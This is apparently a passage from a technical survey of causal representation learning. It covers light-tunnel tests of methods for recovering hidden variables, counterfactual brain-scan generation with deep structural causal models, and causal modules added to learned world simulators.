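Recovering the variables is useful because it makes it possible to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has tried. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its conditions, two models that fit the same environments differ by a transformation of the hidden variables, as the two lamp worlds differ by a rotation. The models agree on a new environment exactly when that transformation also matches the way the hidden variables' distribution changes there, so two models that fit every existing dataset perfectly may still disagree about a new environment.

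### Other sources of information

Some methods use several simultaneous observations of the same scene, called views, instead of interventions. For example, a photograph and a light-meter reading may both depend on a lamp's colour, while only the photograph depends on a filter in front of the camera. A multiview method can isolate what the views share by training a separate network on each view and making the networks' outputs match. In theory, this is guaranteed to recover the shared variables only as a block, without necessarily separating them from one another. A related approach uses pairs of images taken before and after an intervention.

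CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and colleagues published in 2022, learns from time series. It needs a record of which hidden variable someone intervened on at each step, and assumes that variables affect one another only from one step to the next. A later version, iCITRIS, allows effects within a step.

Passive data can be enough to identify hidden variables if they are discrete and meet further conditions. Yes-or-no variables cannot be blended continuously with one another, so there are far fewer alternatives to rule out. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tested a method of this kind on 10,000 simulated images of a seesaw, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. In the simulation, two variables affect a third, which affects a fourth, and the method recovered this graph exactly. This was a favourable case because no other graph implies the same independences. To interpret the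 learned variables, the researchers switched them on one at a time and looked at which parts of the image changed.

### A tunnel with known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on data they have simulated to fit their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a light tunnel, a physical apparatus of the type that also supplied test data for CDFM.

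The tunnel has a light source with red, green and blue LEDs at one end. The light passes through two polarising filters on rotating frames and reaches a camera. A computer sets the brightness of the three colours and the angles of the two filters, and these five inputs are the hidden variables. Other sensors measure light intensity at three points along the tunnel, the current the light source draws, and the filter angles.

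Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes. The filters follow Malus's law, multiplying the light's intensity by cos²(θ1 − θ2), where θ1 and θ2 are their angles, so a difference of 60 degrees lets through a quarter of the light that aligned filters do. When the difference is near 90 degrees, the colours also shift, because the filters do not dim all wavelengths equally.

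The tunnel suits these methods because the true variables are known and the computer can draw their values from any SCM a method requires. Its images are also much simpler than the computer-game scenes where some of these methods had succeeded. To check that the images contain the necessary information, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs. On new images, its predictions accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the inputs (R² = 0.976).

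Real images are noisy, unlike most simulated ones. The LEDs flicker about 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera's timing, and the camera adds its own errors. The filter angles change how strong this noise is relative to the signal, so the noise is not simply a random amount added to each pixel.

As a control, Gamella and colleagues built a noise-free simulator. It computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and produces images with a small neural network trained on a separate set of about 109,000 tunnel photographs. Each method received both real and simulated data for the same kinds of input.

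### The contrastive method and CITRIS

Gamella and colleagues chose the method by Buchholz and colleagues, which they call contrastive, to represent the methods that use interventions. They drew the five inputs from a linear SCM with bell-curve noise, as the method's theory requires. They took 10,000 photographs without intervention and 10,000 more for each input after shifting that input's average, 60,000 in all.

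The CITRIS test used a recording of 100,000 time steps. Red changed at random, green moved towards red's previous value, and blue moved towards green's. The first filter also turned at random, and the second turned towards or away from it depending on whether blue was brighter than red. On 70% of the steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value, and CITRIS received a record of which input was set.

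| | Real data | Simulated data | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: correlation with true variables | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: R² for the matching variable | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for any other variable | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0 |

The correlation in the first row is averaged over the five inputs, using the pairing of inputs with learned variables that gives the highest score. The graph errors are averaged over five runs, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors. On simulated images the contrastive method made exactly two errors in every run, equivalent to one reversed or misplaced arrow. On real images its graphs varied widely between runs. Gamella and colleagues also made the task easier by keeping as many arrows as the true graph has, a number nobody would know in an ordinary application.

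The paper attributes the contrastive method's failure to noise in the images, which may hide which hidden variable an intervention shifted. Changing the settings didn't help, since none of the 54 combinations tested scored above 0.36. Noise is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the simulator also smooths out fine details such as reflections from the filter frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test this explanation more directly.

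CITRIS failed on both kinds of data, so noise cannot be the main reason. The part of its output assigned to one input contained little information about that input, and sometimes much more about a different one. Gamella and colleagues suspect that an error in one of its many interacting components spreads to the rest, but they did not find the cause. They skipped the original developers' step of using the true variables to choose between versions of the model, because those variables would not be known in practice. Checks during training suggested that skipping it did not affect the final scores.

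### Partial success with several views

The multiview method, by Dingling Yao and colleagues, did better. Gamella and colleagues divided the tunnel's outputs into four views: the images, the current and light readings taken before the second filter, and the reading from each of the two angle sensors. The images depend on all five inputs, the current and light readings only on the colours, and each angle sensor's reading only on its own filter.

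The method recovered the colours from the first two views. In one configuration, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue. R² was also 0.62 for the second filter's angle, which the two views do not share. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the SCM made the inputs depend on one another, so the colours carry some information about the angles.

Pairing the images with an angle sensor should have been easier, because the sensor measures the angle almost perfectly. The sensor network learned to pass on the sensor's reading, but the image network failed to extract the angle. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image network on labelled examples, it recovered both angles with an R² of 0.993. The images therefore contained the information and the network could represent it, but training without labels did not recover it. Results on simulated data were similar.

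### Wrong assumptions or failed training

A theorem about recovering causal variables typically states that, given unlimited data that meet its assumptions, the best solution to a training problem contains the true variables. Gamella and colleagues distinguish two ways a method can still fail. The data may violate the assumptions, or training may not reach the best solution.

The contrastive method did well on simulated images, so they attribute its failure to a wrong assumption about the mixing function. They conclude that the other two methods probably failed because of some combination of wrong assumptions and unsuccessful training, but they can't rule out too little data or an unsuitable network.

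 To exclude simple bugs, Gamella and colleagues reproduced the methods' original synthetic experiments, searched over settings and consulted the original developers.

The researchers acknowledge several limits of the test. The computer drew the five inputs from an artificial SCM, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about how causes behave in nature. They chose methods partly based on whether usable code was available. A method that passed could still fail on a more complicated system, so failures are more informative than successes.

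They also published an erratum after discussions with Locatello and colleagues. It mainly clarifies whether the tunnel's mixing function is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different images, as many of the theorems require. The corrected paper states that it is, and the R² of 0.993 for the angles supports this. Malus's law gives a reason for doubt, because turning both filters by the same amount leaves the intensity unchanged, but the images presumably still differ in faint ways, such as in reflections from the frames. The second view is not injective, since different colours can give similar readings, but the multiview method succeeded with this view. The erratum also corrects a statement about interpreting R² for that method.

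### After the tunnel test

No later study appears to have recovered all five inputs from the tunnel's images without labels. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) instead uses the images to study how well predictions carry over to new conditions, and *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) does something similar with the tunnel's sensor readings.

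Locatello also co-wrote *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a different way to judge learned variables. The paper treats them as indirect measurements of the true variables and examines when such measurements are good enough for a particular causal question. It introduces a score based on statistical tests and applies it to simulations and to videos from an ecological study. This standard may be more useful in practice, because a scientist who wants to estimate one effect doesn't need to recover every variable in the scene.

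CausalVerse, a benchmark by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, tests methods on a wider range of scenes. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 simulated scenes, including falling objects, robots and city traffic. The simulator records the true variables, and researchers can change it to satisfy or violate a method's assumptions. On three kinds of still image, the average scores were:

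| Method | Correlation with true variables | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

When R² is high but correlation is low, the learned numbers together contain most of the information about the variables but mix them. In the two-lamp example, W1 and W2 together determine Z1 and Z2 exactly, so R² is 1, but each one alone has a correlation of only 0.71 with either lamp. An equal blend of three independent variables would have a correlation of 0.58 with each. Contrastive Learning and Multiview are designed to recover only blocks of variables, so their low correlations don't mean they failed at that task.

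These scenes also violated some of the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change relies on differences between environments. It could need 15 environments for a scene with seven hidden variables, but it had four. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough environments, the method's correlation clearly improved. In another test they gave the method wrong environment labels, and its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. On video, none of the five methods they tested had a correlation above 0.26. CausalVerse has no sensor noise, so testing on it would not reveal the problem that Gamella and colleagues suspect in the contrastive method.

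A better training task may close part of the gap. Li, Sun and colleagues changed only the network's training task on two CausalVerse scenes, keeping the causal assumptions fixed. With the usual task, reconstructing the input, the correlation was 0.48 on images and 0.25 on video. Training the network to match related observations and tell unrelated ones apart raised the correlation to 0.62 and 0.36, while training it to fill in hidden parts of the input lowered it to 0.38 and 0.08. Most theorems barely cover the choice of training task.

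The problem is easier if somebody labels the variables first. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated images labelled with the value of every variable, then used interventions to find the graph. In a controlled test with falling dominoes, 1,800 interventional images were enough to recover the true graph, while the same number of extra passive images left six arrows without a direction. Across eight tasks, their full system recovered the graph without error on two and made four to nine errors on each of the others.

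## Generating counterfactual medical images with neural mechanisms

Ding and colleagues made their task easier by labelling every variable in advance. Medical archives often contain such labels already. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, records each participant's age and sex alongside their brain scan. Software can measure the volumes of the brain and its ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at its centre. These variables and the scan itself can go straight into an SCM. But a scan has tens of thousands of pixels, and nobody could write down the equation that turns two volumes into a picture of a brain.

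*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) used neural networks for the equations in a structural causal model. People draw the causal graph, and the networks learn the mechanisms from data. The model can then generate a new scan showing what a particular person's brain would look like if they were twenty years older.

### Building the model

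The graph for the brain scans has five variables. Age and sex affect brain volume, age and brain volume affect ventricle volume, and the two volumes affect the image. Pawlowski and colleagues assumed that the noise terms are independent, which rules out hidden confounders.

For the volumes they used normalising flows. A flow turns noise with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into the variable, and it can also run in reverse. For given causes, each noise value produces one volume, and each volume comes from one noise value. If v = f(u; a, b) gives ventricle volume from noise u, age a and brain volume b, then

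p(v | a, b) = p(u) / |∂f/∂u|, where u = f⁻¹(v; a, b)

The denominator is needed because a function that spreads the same noise over a wider range of volumes makes each volume less likely. Training adjusts f to make the recorded volumes as likely as possible.

A flow for a whole image needs a lot of computation, because every intermediate step has to hold as many numbers as the image. Pawlowski and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder (VAE) for the scan. One network, the encoder, compresses the scan and its causes into a short code z. A second network, the decoder, takes z and the causes and calculates an expected brightness μ and a spread σ for every pixel. A second noise term u, with one number per pixel, covers whatever the decoder gets wrong:

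image = μ(z, causes) + σ · u

The image's background noise thus consists of z and u. Broad features such as the layout of the folds go mostly into z, and fine detail goes into u. Training favours codes from which the decoder can rebuild the scan, and penalises codes that fall too far from a fixed bell curve.

### The same brain at seventy

Suppose that the volume equations for women came out as follows, in millilitres (the numbers are invented):

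- brain ← 1,400 − 4 × age + u_b
- ventricles ← 60 + 0.5 × age − 0.05 × brain + u_v

A 50-year-old woman has a brain volume of 1,150 and a ventricle volume of 32. Without noise, the first equation would give 1,200, so u_b is −50. The second would give 60 + 25 − 57.5 = 27.5, so u_v is 4.5. To complete abduction, the encoder supplies z, and comparing the scan with the decoder's output gives the pixel noise.

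Now set her age to 70 and keep all the noise. Her brain volume becomes 1,400 − 280 − 50 = 1,070, and her ventricle volume becomes 60 + 35 − 53.5 + 4.5 = 46. Of the 14 ml increase in the ventricles, 10 ml comes directly from age and 4 ml from the smaller brain. The decoder then runs with the same z for the old and the new volumes. If σ is constant, as it was in this study, the new scan is

new scan = old scan + μ(z, new volumes) − μ(z, old volumes)

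Suppose a pixel at the edge of a ventricle has a brightness of 0.62, and the decoder gives 0.60 for the old volumes and 0.35 for the new ones. The 0.02 that the decoder missed carries over, so the pixel's new brightness is 0.37. The decoder's own pictures tend to be blurry, but the new scan keeps its fine detail because what the decoder missed is added back.

The graph has no arrow from age to the image, so age affects the image only through the volumes. Changing a patient's age without recomputing the volumes would return her original scan.

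In the study, increasing the age slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, but did not change the pattern of the cortical folds. Changing the ventricle volume directly had a much more localised effect. The method needs a value for every variable, but archives do not always have them all. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a later version with an added component, which the paper describes as inferring the causes from the image when labels are missing.

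### Why the noise must be recoverable

A model that drew fresh noise could still produce the brain of a 70-year-old woman, but it would be a different woman's brain.

For a single number such as ventricle volume, recovering the noise is easy if more noise always means a larger volume. The noise is then the person's rank among people with the same causes. Someone at the 90th percentile for her age and brain volume would stay at the 90th percentile after the intervention. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* that passive data then determine a single counterfactual, provided that the graph is right and the noise terms are independent. If more noise doesn't always mean a larger volume, the data can be consistent with more than one outcome for the individual, as with the coin in models A and B.

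Images have no such ranking, because the code has many dimensions. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, acknowledge that several codes may fit the data equally well in a VAE of this kind, for the reason Locatello and colleagues gave. A stricter method, from *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025), can restore uniqueness. It generalises the ranking idea to many dimensions by requiring a flow that carries noise to images with the least total movement. Vishnubhatla and colleagues note that developers can impose this condition only during training.

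Even a code z that rebuilds the scan perfectly may give useless counterfactuals. The encoder sees the whole scan, so z can end up containing the size of the ventricles. The decoder then gets the size from both z and the ventricle volume it is given, and may rely on z alone. If it does, changing the ventricle volume leaves the ventricles in the image unchanged. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call this ignored counterfactual conditioning. They found that it can happen even when the same network responds correctly to the causes in images generated from random noise, so checking random samples would not reveal it.

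Their remedy starts with separate networks that predict each cause from an image. They then change the causes at random, generate the counterfactual images, and adjust the image mechanism until the predictors recover the requested values. A constraint keeps the mechanism from fitting the real scans worse than before. They applied this to brain scans and chest X-rays of 192 × 192 pixels, using a hierarchical VAE, which has many layers of codes instead of one. The predictors' results for the variable that had been changed were:

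| Variable changed | Measure | Before the remedy | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricle volume (brain) | average error | 3.9 ml | 1.8 ml |
| Brain volume (brain) | average error | 64 ml | 25 ml |
| Age (brain) | average error | 4.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Sex (brain) | AUC | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Age (chest) | average error | 10.1 years | 6.6 years |
| Fluid around the lungs (chest) | AUC | 0.72 | 0.98 |

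AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The improvements are large, but the same predictors guided the training and evaluated the images, so some of the gain may come from changes that affect the predictors' outputs without looking right to a radiologist.

The problem persists in newer work. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) cites it as a reason for fine-tuning and discusses guiding the process with a segmentation network, which outlines anatomical structures.

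### Digits with known counterfactuals

Nobody can scan the same woman at 50 and, at the same moment, at 70. To measure errors directly, Pawlowski and colleagues turned to handwritten digits that they had altered by computer. They made the thickness t of the pen stroke a cause of its brightness i, where ε is bell-curve noise and S is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1:

i = 191 × S(0.5ε + 2t − 5) + 64

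With ε = 0, thickening a stroke from 2 to 4 raises its brightness from 115 to 246. The same program can produce the true counterfactual image.

The experiment compared three models on increasing a digit's thickness by 2. A model in which the image depended on neither thickness nor brightness left the digit unchanged and had an average pixel error of 41.6. A model that lacked only the arrow from thickness to brightness drew a thicker digit at the old brightness, with an error of 31.8. The model with the correct graph had an error of 17.6. All three used similar networks, so most of the improvement probably comes from the arrows.

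Better networks also improve accuracy. On an extended version of the digits, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues reduced the average brightness error under mixed interventions from 9.6 to 2.2 and raised the share of images that still showed the intended digit from 89.5% to 99.2%.

### Three substitute tests

For real scans, researchers check properties that any correct counterfactual must have. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns three such properties from Pearl's theory into tests.

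| Test | Procedure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Set a cause to the value it already has, and measure how far the image moves | Any error in how the model carries out a real change |
| Effectiveness | Change a cause, and see whether a predictor finds the new value in the image | Whether the image still shows the same person, and errors in the predictor |
| Reversibility | Change a cause, change it back, and compare the result with the original | Changes that are wrong but easy to undo |

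*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on composition and reversibility, but does poorly on effectiveness. Vishnubhatla and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one editing method to change whether celebrities in photographs were bald. The method scored 0.04 out of 1 for effectiveness, but its images stayed closer to the originals than any other method's because it had hardly changed them. The researchers therefore give no credit for preserving identity unless the requested change has taken place.

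The opposite failure is harder to detect. One of their networks produced nearly the same face for many different requests. The faces had the requested attribute and were about as far from the originals as genuine counterfactuals typically are, so the problem did not show up in either score.

Monteiro and colleagues cite theorems showing that the three properties hold in every causal model and together are sufficient to characterise counterfactuals. Even if better measurement showed that a method satisfied them perfectly, it would therefore show only that the method agrees with some SCM, not necessarily the right one, since models A and B both satisfy all three.

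Pawlowski and colleagues suggest comparing a generated scan with a real scan of the same person taken a few years later, which approximates a counterfactual for age. This seems the most informative check available for individuals, although illness or a new scanner could also change the second image. Generated images can also be checked against known trends across groups. *Causal Spatio-Temporal Neural Distance Fields for Counterfactual Cardiac Anatomy* (2026) generates moving three-dimensional hearts. Lowering the age gave a left atrium that was smaller during contraction and changed more in size over the heartbeat, consistent with the known decline in atrial function with age. Such a match supports the average effect but doesn't show whether any one heart is right.

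### Diffusion and flow models

Much of the recent work replaces the VAE with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. Running the steps in reverse turns a real image into a noise map, from which the model can regenerate the image under new causes. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) is an early example with only two variables. *Modeling Causal Mechanisms with Diffusion Models for Interventional and Counterfactual Queries* (Chao, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2023) gives every variable in the graph a diffusion model, whose encoding acts as a proxy for the background noise. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) infers a code for the image's content as well as a noise map.

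Flow matching is a closely related method in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to an image along a straight line. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses this method for chest X-rays.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues question whether inversion, which turns an image into noise, counts as abduction. Abduction infers the noise of a stated causal model and is as trustworthy as that model's assumptions, whereas inversion only finds some input from which a network reproduces the image. The two coincide if developers trained the network as the SCM's image mechanism, but not if they used an already trained image generator.

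To find out what inversion contributes, they compared it with a direct method that skips it. At each step, the direct method computes the network's velocity under the old causes and under the new ones, and moves the image by the difference. If the causes have not changed, the difference is zero and the image does not change. Both methods use the SCM to calculate the new causes.

The comparison used one network and 273 brain images, three slices from each of 91 people in a public study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The requested change was to enlarge the ventricles to the 95th percentile. Distances are measured on a perceptual scale where identical images score 0.

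| | Inversion | Direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested change delivered | 82% | 47% |
| Distance from the original with no change requested | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Median distance after the change | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Distance after making the change and undoing it | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Unstable images | 15 | 0 |

Inversion produced far more of the intended change, but reversing an edit left the image almost three times as far from the original as a typical edit had moved it. The direct method preserved the brain better without inferring any image noise, though partly because it changed the image less. Neither result would be good enough to show a doctor how a particular patient's ventricles would look at a given size.

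Whole three-dimensional scans are even harder to generate. *Latent 3D Brain MRI Counterfactual* (Peng, Xia et al., 2024) places the causal model in a compressed representation of the scan. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (Sun, Peng et al., 2025) converts six generative models into three-dimensional counterfactual methods and cites the lack of a standard evaluation protocol as one of the field's obstacles. Researchers still use flows for two-dimensional slices. *MACAW* (Vigneshwaran et al., 2026) trains a flow with a built-in causal structure on data from more than 23,000 UK Biobank participants, and its counterfactuals highlight brain changes known to accompany ageing.

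### Why a perfect fit is not enough

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows why even a large network trained on many scans need not learn the right mechanisms without help. It defines a neural causal model as an SCM whose equations are neural networks, and proves that for any SCM, some neural causal model gives the same answers to every observational, interventional and counterfactual question.

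That flexibility is also the problem, because a network can equally well represent a wrong SCM that fits the data perfectly, such as the rival hypertension model in which the drug has no effect.

Xia and colleagues build the graph into the network by restricting which variables each equation may use and which equations may share noise. To test whether an effect is identified, one can then train the network twice, once to make the effect as large as the data allow and once to make it as small as they allow. If the two results differ, the graph and the data do not determine the effect.

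The same limits apply to images. In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove that counterfactual editing is impossible from images and their labels alone. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) adds that with a hidden confounder, even a known graph and a perfect fit may not determine how images respond to an intervention.

Suppose a hospital scanned most of its older patients on an old machine that produces grainy images. If the graph has an arrow from age to the image but leaves out the machine, a network that fits these scans perfectly will make a patient's scan grainier when it generates her at an older age. *Leveraging Vision Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image Attribute Relationships* (Kumar, 2025) reports errors of this general kind in large models that edit images from written instructions. The edits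 were high quality but relied partly on spurious correlations and quirks of the dataset.

The deep SCMs for brain scans avoid part of the problem by assuming no hidden confounders. This assumption is enough to identify average effects, but not how one person's scan would change, which also depends on how the image mechanism uses its noise. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues accept this limitation and rely on the substitute tests.

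### What a reader can inspect

The brain graph has six arrows, and a neurologist can dispute each of them. She might object that ageing changes the brain in ways the two volumes don't capture, and ask for an arrow from age to the image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar revision, adding an arrow from sex to the image and a variable for the type of MRI scan. The equations for the volumes are flows, which are harder to read than a formula, but each produces a single number, so anyone can plot ventricle volume against age.

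The image mechanism is much less transparent. The network that Vishnubhatla and colleagues trained from scratch on photographs has 131 million parameters, and reading them would not explain why it produced a particular face. For brain scans, they gave each cause its own spatial pattern, which is scaled by the cause's value and fed into the network. A reader could see where in the image each cause enters, but not what the later layers do with it. Beyond that, one can only change an input and see which pixels change. Pawlowski and colleagues warn that using black boxes as mechanisms may add to doubts about identification, and they advise caution in healthcare.

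This division helps to locate errors. If the ventricles in a generated scan are too large, a reader can compare their measured volume with the volume the SCM specified. If the specified volume was wrong, she can check the age, the arrows and the curve that led to it. If it was right but the image didn't match it, she has no equation to read to find out why.

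## Adding causal structure to learned simulators

The brain-scan models produce one still picture at a time. A robot or self-driving car has to predict how a whole scene will change from moment to moment, partly because of its own actions. Engineers usually train simulators for this purpose without drawing a causal graph.

### What a learned simulator can answer

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, set out the usual design. An encoder compresses the history of observations and actions into a list of numbers, the hidden state s. A transition network F then predicts the next state from the current one and an action a:

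next state = F(s, a)

To look further ahead, the program feeds the prediction back into F with another action. A planner tries many sequences of actions this way and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Some simulators turn each predicted state back into pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, instead predicts the encoder's output for the next observation.

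A planner needs P(next state | s, do(a)), but training on records gives P(next state | s, a). The two are equal if the hidden state blocks every back-door path from the action to the outcome. This is true if the actions in the records were random, or if whoever chose them used only information that the hidden state also contains. An agent that learns by trial and error often meets this condition because it chooses its actions from its own hidden state, but recordings of people often don't meet it.

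Suppose that on 10% of drives past a parked van, a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The driver can see the pedestrian's feet under the van, but the car's camera can't. The driver brakes 90% of the time when someone is there and 5% of the time when nobody is. With a pedestrian there, the chance of a near miss is 20% if the driver brakes and 80% otherwise. With nobody there, it is zero. These invented numbers give the following chances of a near miss:

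| | In the driving logs | If someone imposes the action |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 13.3% | 2% |
| Don't brake | 0.9% | 8% |

Braking cuts the risk of a near miss by three quarters. Because the pedestrian is a confounder, a simulator trained on the logs would predict that braking makes a near miss about 14 times as likely, and a planner using the simulator would avoid the brake.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, analyse this problem for systems with linear equations and Gaussian noise. They prove that even the best predictor trained on confounded logs has extra squared error that grows with the square of the hidden factor's influence. In their simulation, raising this influence from 0 to 1 increased the error of an ordinary sequence model from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04. In another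 test, the gap between the two models' errors shrank by about half when the recorded variables revealed more about the hidden factor, as a camera image might if it included the pedestrian's shadow.

Questions about other objects are harder to answer. F takes only the agent's own action as input, so predicting what would happen if another car braked requires knowing which numbers in the hidden state represent that car and changing them. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that a suitably trained JEPA can separate d hidden variables if, among other conditions, 2d + 1 actions change their mechanisms in sufficiently different ways and the noise is independent of the actions. The driving logs violate the independence condition because the unseen pedestrian is part of the noise and also affects the braking.

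A counterfactual about a past drive also requires the noise from that drive, just as the brain scans required each patient's own noise.

### The CausalVAE plug-in

In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried to add causal structure to existing simulators by inserting a module between the encoder and the transition network. The module is based on CausalVAE, an earlier variational autoencoder for still images, in which hidden variables affect one another along a learned graph. The encoder turns an image into a state z, the module revises z to z̃, and the transition network predicts the next state from z̃ and the action.

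Inside the module, a matrix A has an entry for each possible arrow, giving its strength. To keep the graph free of loops, training adds a penalty:

tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − d

Here d is the number of variables, A ∘ A squares every entry of A, and tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix exponential. The exponential is a sum of powers, and the diagonal of the k-th power measures the routes of k arrows that lead from a variable back to itself. The penalty is therefore zero only if there are no such routes. For two variables that affect each other with strength 1, the penalty is about 1.09, and deleting either arrow brings it to zero.

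Training has three stages.

1. Train the encoder and the transition network to predict the next state, as in an ordinary simulator.
2. Freeze both and train the causal module. It has to reproduce z, keep A free of loops, and match labels taken from the simulator, such as the positions and velocities of objects.
3. Freeze the encoder and the module, and retrain the transition network on predictions several steps long. Its input is now a mixture of z and z̃.

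The model needs the labels only during training. Ding and colleagues prove that the second stage recovers the true graph, but the proof assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and labels that determine what each hidden variable means. The labels supply the variables to the module, which in effect avoids the hardest part of the light-tunnel problem.

They added the module to eight simulators in four simple environments: three bodies moving under gravity, flat shapes, three-dimensional cubes, and an artificial "chemistry" task. For each counterfactual question, they changed a variable, such as one body's horizontal position, at a recorded moment and ran the environment forward to find the correct outcome. The model had to rank this outcome above a set of wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which it did so, without and with the module. The first two columns of results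 are averages over the eight simulators, calculated from the published scores.

| Environment | Factual, one step ahead | Counterfactual | Best counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 89.4 → 94.5 | 12.4 → 23.7 | 22.5 → 41.0 |
| Chemistry | 99.4 → 89.1 | 25.0 → 28.3 | 52.6 → 35.9 |
| Flat shapes | 78.3 → 79.8 | 45.3 → 48.2 | 67.1 → 68.5 |
| Cubes | 57.1 → 58.0 | 25.8 → 26.9 | 39.9 → 41.7 |

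Counterfactual accuracy rose in 21 of the 32 pairings and fell in 10. The paper's headline figure, a gain of 102.5% on gravity, is the average of the eight simulators' percentage gains. More than two thirds of it comes from two simulators whose accuracy rose from about 11% to 41%. In chemistry, a plain autoencoder without the module had the best score. The drop in factual accuracy there comes almost entirely from one simulator, which fell from 99.5% to 16%.

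These questions are counterfactual only in a limited sense. They are about what would follow if the state before the outcome were different, so the model does not have to infer noise from an outcome that has already occurred. They are closer to questions about intervening on another object than to the replays of sepsis patients.

It's also doubtful that the causal module produced most of the gain. Ding and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using one simulator on the gravity task:

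| Version | Factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 88.0 | 11.5 |
| Full system | 91.0 | 31.0 |
| Causal module bypassed | 80.0 | 27.7 |
| No matching to labels | 9.0 | 26.7 |
| No controlled mixing of z and z̃ | 1.3 | 13.7 |

With the module bypassed, about five sixths of the counterfactual gain remained, so most of the gain seems to come from the rest of the training procedure. The module improved factual prediction only when it had labels. The full system scored slightly lower than the original simulator (52.2 against 53.0) on a measure that also gives credit for ranking the right answer second or third. In the main comparison, the same simulator with the module scored only 15% on counterfactuals, which suggests that the details of training matter a great deal.

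The matrix A is the readable part of the system. Ding and colleagues compared it with a matrix derived from the equations of gravity and found similar overall patterns, though they did not require individual entries to match. The entries could not have matched exactly, because bodies under gravity attract each other, while the penalty forbids mutual influence. The matrix only shapes the state that goes into the transition network, an ordinary neural network that makes the predictions.

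### Hiding objects and querying a simulator in words

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that divides each video frame into slots, ideally one per object. During training, some objects are hidden throughout the recent past, except in the earliest frame, and the model has to infer from the other objects where the hidden ones went. It cannot do this well by assuming that each object keeps moving as before, so it has to learn how objects interact, though it does not represent those interactions in an explicit graph.

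They tested this on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Hiding four objects at a time raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, hiding two objects raised it from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

Hiding an object changes the model's input but not what happens in the scene. Suppose two cars always brake together because both drivers obey the same traffic light. A model that has to predict a hidden car's movements will learn to infer them from the other car, even though forcing one car to stop would not stop the other. Nam and colleagues state that they use "causal" to mean predictive links from past to future that remain stable when objects are hidden, and they do not claim to identify true causes.

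*Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann et al., 2024) gives a language model a causal simulator to consult. The simulator learns from images paired with descriptions of actions, such as a note that a gripper moved to the right. It builds on BISCUIT, which finds hidden causal variables from interactions and assumes that the actions affect each variable in a distinct on-or-off pattern that varies over time. A few labels then connect the learned variables to words. During planning, the language model proposes an action, the simulator predicts the next state and describes it in text, and the process repeats.

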